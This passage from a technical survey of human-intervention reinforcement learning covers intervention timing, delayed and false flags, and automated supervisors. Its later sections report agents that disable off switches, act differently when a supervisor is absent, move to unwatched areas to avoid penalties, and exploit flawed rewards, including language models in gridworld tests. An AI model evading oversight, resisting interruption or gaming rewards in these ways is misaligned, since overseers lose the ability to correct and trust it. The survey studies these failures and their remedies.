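The difference in training time put PACT at a disadvantage, so it doesn't explain PACT's higher success rate. The SiLRI comparison is the most closely matched, but its conditions were hard for HIL-SERL. Objects could move by up to 30 cm and the gripper could rotate freely, whereas earlier studies had kept movement below 10 cm. Zhao and colleagues say that HIL-SERL needs a tightly limited workspace because its critic depends on the robot's own experience. In the OHP-RL study, HACO was the only reinforcement learning method without a task reward, so its scores are weak evidence about its use of interventions. Mo and colleagues also changed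 PVP, labelling only the first step of each takeover and lowering the label from 1 to 0.1.

Scores from different studies can't be ranked against each other. HIL-SERL's success rate was 100% on Res-HIL's easier peg task, 73% on PACT's block insertion and 0% on SiLRI's knot task. The direct test of OHP-RL against SiLRI is therefore more informative than each method's margin over HIL-SERL. *ReF-HIL* (2026) also compares methods directly by running the public code for HIL-SERL, SiLRI and HG-DAgger on one robot and five tasks. That comparison may still favor ReF-HIL, because the researchers had to adapt the code to their own robot and know their own method best.

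The operator can affect the results as much as the algorithm does. Zhao and colleagues had a skilled and an unskilled person each train a robot to push the T-shaped block. With SiLRI, the success rate stayed around 74% late in training. HG-DAgger averaged 63% after an hour, but the lower end of its range was 40%. Each person did only one training run per method, so we can't distinguish the effect of the operator's skill from ordinary variation between runs.

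## When people actually intervene, and what delay and error do to the signal

RLIF penalises the step before a takeover on the assumption that the supervisor objected to that step. PVP labels the overridden action −1 on the assumption that the supervisor had a better one. If people step in for other reasons, or several steps late, both methods mark the wrong actions as bad.

### Three models of the decision to step in

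In the simplest model of intervention, a person reacts to one bad action, so whether they intervene depends only on the current state and action. Luo and colleagues simulated supervisors this way, as did Pronovost and colleagues.

A person standing next to a robot usually can't see an action before the robot carries it out. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, therefore assume that the supervisor reacts to a prediction. The supervisor has a mental model of the robot, π̂, and intervenes when their own action seems much better than what they expect the robot to do:

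P(intervention | s) = E_a∼π_h [ Φ( Q(s, a) − E_a′∼π̂ [ Q(s, a′) ] − c ) ]

Here π_h is the supervisor's own policy, Q is the value of an action for the task, and c is the effort of stepping in. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and a model of this form is called a *probit* model. Korkmaz and Bıyık also assume that the supervisor chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp Q(s, a). A difference between two Q-values then equals a difference between two log-probabilities, so the formula becomes

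P(intervention | s) = E_a∼π_h [ Φ( E_a′∼π̂ [ log π_h(a | s) − log π_h(a′ | s) ] − c ) ]

which needs neither a reward nor a critic.

Suppose that driving safely past the ledge is worth 0 to the delivery robot's supervisor, a fall is worth −4, and c = 2. If the supervisor expects a fall with probability 0.75, the gap is 3 and the probability of an intervention is Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. After watching the robot pass safely a few times, the supervisor may lower that estimate to 0.25, and the probability of an intervention drops to Φ(−1) ≈ 0.16, even if the robot is about to make the same move. In this model, the probability of an intervention depends on what the supervisor believes about the robot, and the robot's action has no direct effect on it.

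MILE trains the robot's policy in place of π_h, along with a second network for π̂. Half of the loss measures how well the two networks predict whether the supervisor intervened at each step, so steps without an intervention also train the policy. The other half is behaviour cloning on the corrections. On a real robot arm that had to fit a block through a matching hole, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while other imitation methods barely improved. In a study with ten people, it predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network did.

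MILE also did well against RLIF and HG-DAgger in simulation, but the simulated supervisor intervened according to MILE's own formula. Those results show how well the method learns when its model of the supervisor is correct. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model uses only the immediate state, whereas people may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

Teegavarapu and colleagues built a model that looks further back:

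P(intervention at step t) = α if V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and β otherwise

V*(s) is the value of state s under a well-trained reference policy, so the difference measures the robot's progress over the last k steps. The best fit to real interventions was k = 9 and δ = −0.158. Because δ is negative, a robot that stands still doesn't count as stalled. Its value has to fall by about 0.158 within nine steps, which is a large drop because V* lies roughly between 0 and 1 in these tasks. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe takeovers after both plateaus and drops in value, but the fitted rule covers only drops.

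### How eight people intervened

The data came from Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, in which eight people, all familiar with operating robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm while HIL-SERL trained it. The 24 runs on three tasks produced about 200,000 steps.

Measured against the best action in the same state, the robot's actions were almost equally good where people intervened and elsewhere, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions. Progress over the preceding steps was lower before takeovers for every participant and every task. Some of this may come from the study's protocol, under which participants stepped in when the robot was failing or making too little progress.

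Teegavarapu and colleagues measured the quality of the corrections by estimating how many steps from the goal the robot was after each action and dividing this by the number for the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrective actions and 1.91 for demonstrations. Over the full takeover, progress was slower than the reference policy's would have been in 83.0% of cases, and in 30.1% the robot ended farther from the goal than it started.

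The corrective action had a higher value than the robot's own in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. By this measure, in at least three out of ten corrections, PVP would have labelled the human's action as better when it was not. The measure may underrate the corrections because it uses the values of one trained policy. Under those values, grasping an object from the other side may look like wasted time even if the grasp works.

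The study also tested how well different models predict interventions in held-out data. *Precision* is the share of predicted interventions that really happened, and *recall* is the share of real interventions that the model predicted:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the true intervention rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Reaction to a bad action | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Stalled progress | 0.175 | 0.606 |

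Stalled progress predicts interventions best, but more than four out of five of its predictions are wrong. If the model predicts an intervention at every stalled step, the table implies that people intervened at about 17.5% of stalled steps, nearly four times the 4.6% rate at other steps. The simulated supervisor used α = 0.599 and β = 0.377, which are much higher than these rates, so it may have intervened more readily than the participants did.

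Teegavarapu and colleagues describe both the test data and the data used to choose k and δ as held out, but it is unclear whether the two sets were separate. The comparison also doesn't include MILE.

Other studies also link the decision to intervene to the robot's earlier behavior. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, treat the decision to correct a robot as dependent on its earlier motion, and predict the timing from the whole movement. Knowing the timing helped them infer a person's goal from the start of a correction, but added little to estimates of the exact goal. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on clear signs such as the robot stopping or failing to progress, and one participant gave the robot some time to solve the problem before stepping in.

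### Which learning method wins depends on the supervisor

In the experiment where RLIF failed to learn, four people supervised training with six methods on two of the simulated tasks, for 48 runs. Runs lasted 8,000 steps on the easier task and 12,000 on the other. Q-OIL did best and HG-DAgger learned to some extent, but HIL-SERL, like RLIF, did not learn within these limits.

RLIF may have failed because real takeovers come at the wrong moments for its penalty to work. But HIL-SERL, which doesn't penalise takeovers, also failed, so the budget may have been too small for both methods.

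Teegavarapu and colleagues repeated the comparison with three simulated supervisors. With the one that reacted to stalled progress, the six methods ranked in the same order as they had with people. The one that reacted to bad actions favoured HG-DAgger and made HIL-SERL look worse, while HIL-SERL improved when takeovers came at random. The choice of simulated supervisor could therefore change which method a researcher picks.

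Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck. But the human ranking is uncertain, because it comes from four people and two tasks. Methods with similar scores could easily swap places, and the order of two methods that both failed to learn means little. The stalled-progress model also had an advantage, because Teegavarapu and colleagues had fitted it to interventions on the same kinds of task. The experiment gives stronger evidence that the supervisor model affects the ranking than that this model is right. RLIF's simulation results came from a supervisor that reacted to bad actions, so they might change with a different supervisor model.

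### When the flag comes late

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) suggests several reasons why supervisors intervene late. People get distracted, and some small errors become visible only once they have added up. As the robot improves, people may also trust it to recover by itself. In the paper's experiments, some supervisors waited to see whether the agent would recover, and others took over too late to prevent a crash.

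Trust in a robot may not always delay intervention. Wang and colleagues report from their earlier work that people tend to step in sooner when a robot seems more competent, and sometimes make unnecessary corrections. The timing of interventions may therefore change during training even with the same supervisor, but the direction is hard to predict.

Suppose the delivery robot's two routes join just after the ledge, and the supervisor reacts to the ledge three steps late, when the robot is already driving correctly on the shared stretch. RLIF then penalises a correct step. If a quarter of the runs through this stretch came past the ledge, that step earns −0.25 on average. With γ = 0.9, the backup passes −0.25 × 0.9³ ≈ −0.18 to the move past the ledge and the same amount to the last move on the safe route. The critic's values no longer distinguish the two routes, and both are now lower than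 the value of standing still at the fork, which is 0.

If the routes stay separate, the backup corrects for the delay, as it did on the ramp. The move past the ledge is worth −0.73 and the safe route is still worth 0, because the later state shows which route the robot took.

Pronovost and colleagues tested delay on the simulated lander by having the supervisor stop the run a fixed number of steps after the reason for stopping it arose. If the run ended first, they put the flag on its last step. These are the success rates for some of the delays:

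| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

RLIF's scores varied widely between training runs, so the differences between delays of 4, 8 and 16 steps mean little, but the collapse at 32 steps is clear. RIFT is probably stable mostly because it keeps its policy close to a prior policy, so misplaced penalties are less able to move it away from landing. The lander may also be a favourable test, because its position and speed can still show the effects of an error many steps later.

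Zhu and colleagues try to work out which steps caused a late intervention. They assume that the supervisor adds up the robot's errors over the last w steps and takes over when the total exceeds a tolerance m:

c*(sₜ₋w, aₜ₋w) + … + c*(sₜ, aₜ) > m

where c* is the supervisor's private cost for each action. A distracted supervisor has a high tolerance. After each takeover, the researchers ask the person roughly how much error they had allowed, which lets them compare stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a takeover at a tolerance of 5 must have cost more than 5, and one that led to none at a tolerance of 3 cost at most 3, so the first was worse. If the tolerances were the other way round, the comparison would reveal nothing.

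From many such pairs, a network learns a cost c(s, a) for single steps. Actions that also occur often in stretches without a takeover get a low cost, even if they sometimes come just before one. The policy then minimises

c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a_h‖²

with the second term only for steps under human control. These comparisons alone could lead to poor performance. Zhu and colleagues therefore also add random noise to the supervisor's actions and train the network to give each noisy action a cost equal to the size of the noise. In simulated driving and on a simulated humanoid robot, the method reduced crashes compared with methods that ignore delay. It depends on people being able to judge afterwards how late they were.

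### False alarms and missed interventions

Pronovost and colleagues also made the lander's supervisor unreliable. For false alarms, they set the probability of at least one in a successful run of typical length. For missed interventions, they set the probability of a miss at each step where the supervisor should have intervened:

| Probability of error | False alarms: RLIF | False alarms: RIFT | Misses: RLIF | Misses: RIFT |
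|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

A missed intervention only weakens the penalty. If the supervisor misses a bad action 80% of the time, the action's average reward is −0.2 instead of −1, which is still lower than the 0 for a good action. A false alarm stops the run, so the robot learns nothing about the states it would have reached next. Pronovost and colleagues say that RIFT remains significantly better than RLIF despite false alarms, but at the highest false-alarm rate their success rates are practically equal.

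The results for missed interventions are less impressive than they look, because a bad approach to the ground may last many steps and the supervisor has a new chance to notice at each one. A supervisor who has a 90% chance of missing each bad step still catches at least one of 20 with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. Misses in the experiment are also independent of one another. If a person never notices a certain kind of mistake, its reward stays at 0 however often the robot repeats it.

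### What a step without a flag means

MILE and EIL both treat a step without an intervention as evidence that the supervisor accepted the robot's behaviour. But the supervisor may have been looking away, too tired to react, or waiting to see what the robot would do. In MILE's formula, a higher value of c, the effort of intervening, also makes interventions rarer without improving the robot's behaviour.

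Suppose that 10% of a robot's steps are bad. If an attentive supervisor flags 90% of the bad steps and never raises a false alarm, only 1.1% of the unflagged steps are bad. If a tired supervisor flags 30%, the figure is 7.2%. An unflagged step looks the same in the log in both cases, so an algorithm needs some measure of the supervisor's attention to determine how strongly to treat that step as good.

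As the agent improves, flags become rarer and a larger share of them may be wrong. If a supervisor catches 95% of bad steps and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of good ones, about 91% of the flags are correct when one step in 100 is bad, but only about 9% are correct when one in 10,000 is bad. The supervisor's error rates are the same in both cases. A method that gives every flag the same weight throughout training will learn mostly from false alarms by the end.

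### Programs that decide when to intervene

Saunders and colleagues' Blocker learned from a person's decisions which actions to block. Two systems from 2026 also automate the supervisor, but they assess the robot's progress instead of copying a person's decisions. Both build on HIL-SERL and keep a person available for dangerous situations.

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, first train a value function V on recordings of successful and failed runs. In a successful run, its training labels rise evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and in a failed run they stay at 0. The program then adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate:

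Rₜ = (1 − Vₜ) Σᵢ 0.9ⁱ (0.005 − ΔVₜ₋ᵢ) for i = 0, …, 7

where ΔV is the change in value over one step. A network predicts Rₜ, and the program intervenes when σ(Rₜ) reaches 0.5, with σ as in OHP-RL's gate. It then searches its memory for a similar situation from which an earlier run reached a state of higher value. A second policy steers the robot towards that state for up to eight steps, and the learning algorithm stores these steps with the rest of the data.

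Since σ(0) = 0.5, the program intervenes whenever Rₜ is at least 0. Deng and colleagues include the factor 1 − Vₜ to make interventions less likely near the end of a task, but it can't change the sign of Rₜ, so it has no effect on the decision if the prediction is exact. The fixed rate of 0.005 also limits the method to fairly short tasks. In a successful run of more than 201 steps, the labels rise by less than 0.005 per step, so even a perfect run would count as stalled throughout. Deng and colleagues' two example runs lasted 42 and 95 steps.

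On five tasks with a real robot arm, the average success rate was 88% with UniIntervene and 81% with HIL-SERL alone. People controlled 14.6% of the training steps with UniIntervene and 34.3% without it. With only 20 test runs per task, the difference in success could be due to chance, but the reduction in human control is large and occurred on every task.

Deng and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.882 for the decision to intervene, where F1 combines precision and recall. The program's training labels came from fixed rules that flag declines, plateaus and sudden drops in V, so the score measures agreement with those rules and doesn't show that the program predicts people far better than Teegavarapu and colleagues' model does. Removing the memory of recovery states left the F1 score unchanged but lowered the success rate on two tasks from 95% to 85%, so success also depends on how the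 program responds after it detects a stall.

UniIntervene's value function and recovery policy stay fixed while the robot learns. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, argue that such a supervisor becomes less suitable as the robot improves, because the robot needs different help and more time on its own. Their system learns during training which of three controllers to use. One is the robot's current policy, another steers the robot back towards a recorded demonstration, and the last, called CodePolicy, carries out a programmed plan for the task. After a controller has run for k steps, the program that chose it receives

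Σⱼ γʲ rₜ₊ⱼ − c_call − c_time min(k / K, 1) for j = 0, …, k − 1

where r is the task reward and K is a fixed reference length. The calling cost c_call is 0 for the robot's own policy and positive for the other two controllers, and c_time discourages long runs of any controller.

The program might still keep choosing a reliable assistant and never detect that the robot no longer needs one. To prevent this, the system regularly makes the robot act alone for a while. The robot passes this test if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. After several passes in a row, the periods without help get longer.

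Across five tasks, UniIntervene++ averaged 89.67% success, compared with 83.67% for both HIL-SERL and UniIntervene. People controlled only 0.77% of the training steps, but people and programs together controlled 56.04%, so the robot's own policy controlled less than half. On a task where the robot had to move a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from 0% to 88%.

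Preparation replaced much of the saved supervision, since somebody has to write the plan that CodePolicy carries out. Lin and colleagues tested removing CodePolicy on two tasks, and the robot learned neither. When the system chose controllers with fixed probabilities instead of learning when to use them, it still reached 75% and 80%, compared with 88% and 85% for the full system.

The human baseline also varied between the two studies. Both had HIL-SERL learn to wipe a whiteboard with the same model of robot arm. People controlled 30.5% of the training steps in the first study and 63.1% in the second, but the success rate was 85% in both. How often an operator steps in evidently depends on more than how much help the robot needs, so percentage reductions in human control are hard to compare across studies.

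### Errors in learned flags

A learned supervisor doesn't get tired, but its flags depend on its estimate of progress. Deng and colleagues warn that a poorly calibrated value function may trigger a recovery too early or too late, and that the recovery policy may not help with failures missing from its memory. A fixed value function will also make the same mistake every time the robot returns to the same state, unlike a person, whose lapses of attention vary from run to run. Pronovost and colleagues' tests used independent random errors, so they provide little evidence of how well RIFT would cope with such a supervisor.

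An unnecessary intervention can also cause a failure. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tested automatic interventions on a vision-language-action model that did not learn during the experiment. Only one of the four tasks benefited. On another, a scripted retreat spoiled runs that would have succeeded, at a rate 12.6 percentage points higher than a placebo intervention did, with a wide interval of 0.8 to 24.2. Training on such a run would wrongly penalise the robot's good behaviour before the retreat, because the log would show an intervention followed by a failure.

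## When agents learn to avoid the supervisor instead of the hazard

An agent can reduce the number of interventions by avoiding the hazard or by going where nobody intervenes. Which of these it learns depends on how the algorithm treats steps where the supervisor chose the action, and on whether an intervention lowers the agent's reward.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. The task reward is correct and nobody penalises the shutdown. But a robot that treats the shutdowns as part of the task has a reason to stay inside, because carrying boxes earns only 0.5 on average.

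Orseau and Armstrong therefore model an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. The agent's actions follow

θI(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θI(s)) π(a | s)

where π is the policy that the agent learns and π_INT is the policy it follows when interrupted. I(s) is how likely state s is to call for an interruption, and θ limits how often the interruption takes effect. The agent is *safely interruptible* if π still becomes optimal for a world with no further interruptions, even as θ rises to 1.

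In one example, an agent can earn 1 per step by moving back and forth between two states, or 0.9 per step by staying in one of them. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, moving is worth 2 in total and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions take away the reward on at least half of the visits to the other state, moving is worth at most 1.75. An agent that learns from the interrupted rewards will then stay, while a safely interruptible agent still learns to move.

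Q-learning is safely interruptible because its target uses the value of the best next action, even if a supervisor forces the agent to take a different one. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes, so interruptions lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by drawing the next action in the target from the agent's own policy. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends safe interruptibility to several agents that learn together.

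The proof requires the agent to try every action in every state again and again, so the supervisor can't interrupt every time. One schedule that satisfies the proof lets an interruption go ahead with probability θ = 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. At a cliff edge where the supervisor always wants to step in, about 200 of the first 10,000 visits would go uninterrupted.

### The off-switch test

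*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this property. An agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. Its path crosses a cell that, half the time, holds it in place until the run ends after 100 steps. The agent can disable this interruption by taking a detour to press a button.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gives the direct route 8 steps and the detour 12. The direct route therefore scores 42 if the run is uninterrupted and −100 if it is interrupted, for an average of −29. The detour always scores 38, so the reward strongly favours pressing the button. The safety score, which the agent never sees, counts only uninterrupted runs, so it is higher for the direct route (42) than for the detour (38).

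Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, did not. But Rainbow's result depended on changing its log to record the action that the interruption forced on the agent instead of the one the agent had proposed.

Saunders and colleagues' scheme logs the agent's proposed action rather than the executed one. This makes the supervisor part of the environment for the learning algorithm, so even Q-learning adapts to the overrides.

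### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a more general account. A *modified-action Markov decision process* has the usual states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function R(s, a) and discount factor, plus a function

P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a runs in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without overrides it equals π(a | s). If a supervisor allows only some actions in each state, it is

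π(a | s) / Z for an allowed action, and 0 for any other

where Z is the total probability that π gives to the allowed actions. Langlois and Everitt call π the *virtual policy* and the actions that really run the *empirical policy*. P_A can depend on the whole of π, so it can also describe a supervisor who tests the policy in one situation before allowing it to act in another.

They distinguish two ways an algorithm might respond to overrides. An algorithm with an *adversarial state incentive* favours policies that steer towards states with less supervision, for example by disabling an off switch. One with an *adversarial policy incentive* favours actions or policies that do not trigger an override in the current state.

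Whether an algorithm has these incentives depends on what it optimises. Three of the four objectives they study use the same equation,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

and differ only in the next action a′:

| Objective | Next action a′ | Resulting policy | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | None, since it scores whole runs | Best with the overrides in place | Yes | Yes |
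| Bellman optimality | The best action in s′ | Best if there were no overrides | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | The agent's own choice in s′ | Best if there were no overrides | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | The action that really runs in s′ | Allows for later overrides but not for one now | Yes | No |

Q-learning is designed to find a Bellman-optimal policy. Its log records each executed action with its true result, and its target is calculated as if the agent will be free to take the best action next. Neither includes P_A, so the solution is the same with or without a supervisor. *Evolution strategies* try many slightly different policies and keep those that collect the most reward. Overrides change the reward a policy collects, so these methods adapt to them without representing the supervisor.

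Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to off-policy versus on-policy learning. But Virtual Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's corrected version of Sarsa, is on-policy and also ignores overrides. HIL-SERL's critic works the same way, so in theory it should give a robot no reason to avoid its operator.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to these solutions if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and, for Virtual Sarsa, gradually stops acting at random. Empirical Sarsa, which learns from the action actually executed, may have no solution to converge to. Suppose an override happens only if the agent always chooses a certain action. That action looks best as long as the agent sometimes chooses another, so the agent should always choose it. But once it does, the override makes another action look best.

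Langlois and Everitt identify the incentives from diagrams of what influences what, which leaves some doubt about them. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) show that the same diagram can support different conclusions depending on how the system was built, and they list Langlois and Everitt's paper among the affected work. This doubt doesn't apply to the column of resulting policies, which follows from the equations.

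### What the four algorithms learned

Langlois and Everitt tested the theory in a small environment with a flawed reward. The agent chooses a real or a simulated task but gets the other one 10% of the time. In the real task, the agent earns 2 for doing the task properly and 3 for exploiting the flaw. In the simulation, these rewards are 0 and 1. Before a real task, the supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task, which carries a penalty of 3.

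They also used the off-switch grid and a smaller version of another of Leike and colleagues' grids, where a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes most later actions random. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the simulation test:

| | Q-learning | Virtual Sarsa | Empirical Sarsa | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task chosen | Real | Real | Simulated | Real |
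| Behaviour in simulation | Exploits | Exploits | Exploits | Does the task |
| Behaviour in the real task | Tries to exploit | Tries to exploit | Tries to exploit | Exploits |
| Average reward | −2.6 | −2.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Disables the off switch | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drinks the whisky | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Doing both tasks properly would earn 1.8 on average. Evolution strategies earned the most, by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking. Q-learning earned much less than 1.8 because it tried to exploit the flaw and the supervisor stopped it every time. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's result arguably the better outcome, since the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the reward.

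All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same result in the simulation test. The off-switch result is less stable for Virtual Sarsa, whose individual runs switched between strategies, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

No algorithm did the right thing in both grids. Ignoring overrides keeps the agent from disabling the switch, but also makes it ignore damage to its own control. A designer can get both right by logging the executed action for the off switch and the proposed action for the whisky, but this works only if the change to the action depends only on the policy's choice in the current state.

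The theory also leaves out *policy-gradient* methods, an important family of algorithms that adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if high rewards followed them. Langlois and Everitt tested one, REINFORCE, on a choice between rewards of 1, 0 and −1, where the override favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. Evolution strategies averaged 0.55, Q-learning −0.46 and REINFORCE −0.54. REINFORCE therefore neither ignored the override as Q-learning did nor adapted successfully, and they leave an exact account of its behaviour to later work. A2C, which pressed the button, is also a policy-gradient method.

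### When the flag carries a penalty

In all of these tests, the override itself costs nothing beyond the task reward that the agent loses. Suppose the designer now subtracts λ for each intervention, and the supervisor's intervention strategy is φ(s, a). The reward becomes r(s, a) − λφ(s, a), and Q-learning's values satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − λφ(s, a) + γ E[ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ]

Q-learning still doesn't account for who will choose the next action, but the reward now depends on the supervisor's behaviour, so even a Q-learning agent gains by reaching states where φ is low. This is an inference from the definitions, and Langlois and Everitt do not state or test it.

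The intervention strategy can be low for two reasons, which are easier to see if we write it as a product:

φ(s, a) = w(s) h(s, a)

where w(s) is the probability that the supervisor is watching in state s, and h(s, a) is the probability that a watching supervisor would object to action a. A harmless action and an unwatched one both bring a penalty of 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

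Suppose the delivery robot works in two yards, each with a ledge. In either yard it can earn 1 per step by taking short cuts past the ledge, or 0.6 by going round. It can also spend one step, for no reward, changing yards. The supervisor watches only the first yard, and steps in after every short cut there without otherwise changing what happens. With γ = 0.9, these are the values for a robot that starts in the first yard:

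| What the robot does | No penalty | λ = 1, one yard watched | λ = 1, both yards watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays and goes round | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Stays and takes short cuts | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes yards and takes short cuts | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the robot takes shortcuts in view of the supervisor. Adding one makes it move to the other yard and take shortcuts there. Increasing the penalty weight λ doesn't help, because nobody records flags in that yard. Interventions drop to zero even though the robot passes a ledge on every step but one.

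If the penalty is the only reward, as in RLIF, going round in the watched yard and doing anything in the other yard both score 0. Random errors during training would probably lead the robot to favour the unwatched yard, much as they seem to have led the simulated lander to hover. RLIF and HIL-SERL use the same underlying algorithm, so this incentive comes from the penalty.

Luo et al. and Pronovost et al. used simulated supervisors that could intervene anywhere, so their results don't show whether a robot would seek out unwatched states. But a supervisor can also be present and miss something, which lowers φ just as absence does. The Road Runner agent earned points from deaths that the Blocker did not detect. Training an agent to avoid a monitor's flags can therefore teach it to evade detection as well as to act safely.

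### The absent supervisor

Another of Leike and colleagues' grids comes closer to testing the inference. The short route to the goal crosses a tile that costs 30 points, but only in runs where a supervisor is present, which is half of them. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The hidden safety score subtracts the 30 points in every run. With the path lengths that Gallego gives, the scores are:

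| Route | Reward, supervisor present | Reward, supervisor absent | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, across the tile | 17 | 47 | 17 |
| Long, around the tile | 41 | 41 | 41 |

Both Rainbow and A2C learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent. Rainbow had ignored interruptions in the off-switch grid, so an algorithm can be indifferent to overrides and still be sensitive to penalties that depend on supervision. The agent in the supervisor test can't affect whether the supervisor is present, so the test shows that it behaves differently when unwatched but doesn't show whether it would move to avoid being watched.

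In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of these grids. Without further training, GPT-5-mini averaged a reward of 28.09 and a safety score of 13.39 in the absent-supervisor grid. The two scores differ because the reward left out the penalty in half the runs. The gap doesn't show that the model took advantage of the supervisor's absence, since all four models tested preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was there.

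Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen models on the visible reward with GRPO, a policy-gradient method. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached a reward of about 40 and a safety score of about 25. If the path lengths are the same as Gallego's, a model that always took the short route would average a reward of only 32, so the trained model must have gone round the tile in many of the watched runs. Crossing the tile in every unwatched run would produce the gap of 15 between reward and safety score. The budget ran out before training had fully converged.

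They also found that a model can get a good safety score by accident. In the off-switch grid, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 for safety, close to the maximum. But its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an object to collect and walked straight into it. Leaving a switch enabled is therefore weak evidence that a model is indifferent to interruptions.

### Indifferent agents and the hazard

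Leaving out the penalty removes the agent's incentive to avoid the supervisor, but also most of what it could have learned from the interventions. In the two-yard example, the robot without a penalty would still be taking short cuts when the supervisor left. It could learn to avoid the ledge through Q-learning on the task reward if it fell often enough and each fall reduced its reward, but the supervisor is there to prevent falls.

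*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) analyses a related problem. If a supervisor always blocks an action in some state, the agent never collects data on that action there, and the Q-values may not converge to those of the unsupervised task. Even an agent that is indifferent to its supervisor can therefore fail to learn whether the blocked action is dangerous.

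Chen blocks an action only when the agent has reached the state by certain paths. Suppose a robot has a faulty motor and must not turn right twice in a row. It can still turn right in any state if its previous move was not a right turn, so it can learn the value of every action. This works for restrictions on sequences of moves, but not for a ledge that is dangerous from every direction. Checking that a rule leaves every action available also requires a known environment without randomness.

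A penalty can teach the robot to avoid the ledge before it ever falls, but only where someone records the flags. If the supervisor watches both yards, the robot learns to take the long way round in both. But if it keeps learning after the supervisor has left, and the log records each missing flag as a 0, it will gradually learn to treat the short cuts as safe again.

### Remedies

Leike and colleagues suggest penalising the *mutual information* between the agent's actions and the supervisor's presence. This measures how much you can infer about one from the other, and it is 0 if the agent acts the same way whether or not the supervisor is present. In the absent-supervisor grid, an agent that always takes the long route earns 41. If the supervisor is present in a fraction p of the runs, an agent that always takes the short route, across the tile, earns 47 − 30p on average. The long route is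 better only if p is above 0.2. Below 0.2, an agent that acts the same way in every run would earn more by crossing the tile.

They also suggest random inspections, so that the agent always has a reason to behave as if someone were watching. The same calculation applies if the agent can't tell when an inspection is coming. A larger penalty would allow fewer inspections, but the designer would need some idea of what the agent gains from the hazard. If some places are never inspected, no penalty is large enough to deter the agent there, as in the second yard.

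Another approach treats a missing flag as missing data instead of as a 0. *Monitored Markov decision processes* separate the reward from the monitor that lets the agent see it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who provides the reward and then leaves. The agent no longer sees any reward, but its task is the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can switch its monitor on and off with a button and receives a penalty for being monitored. Switching the monitor off hides the task's rewards from the agent without changing them.

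For the delivery robot, this would mean estimating h(s, a), what a supervisor would object to, from the watched yard and applying the estimate in both yards. The short cuts would then be worth 0 in the second yard too. This only works if the log records when the supervisor was watching and the yards are similar enough for the estimate to carry over. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem hopeless if the rewards are never observable. Leike and colleagues similarly propose learning a reward that extends the supervisor's wishes to times when the supervisor is absent, but they warn that an agent may exploit small errors in it.

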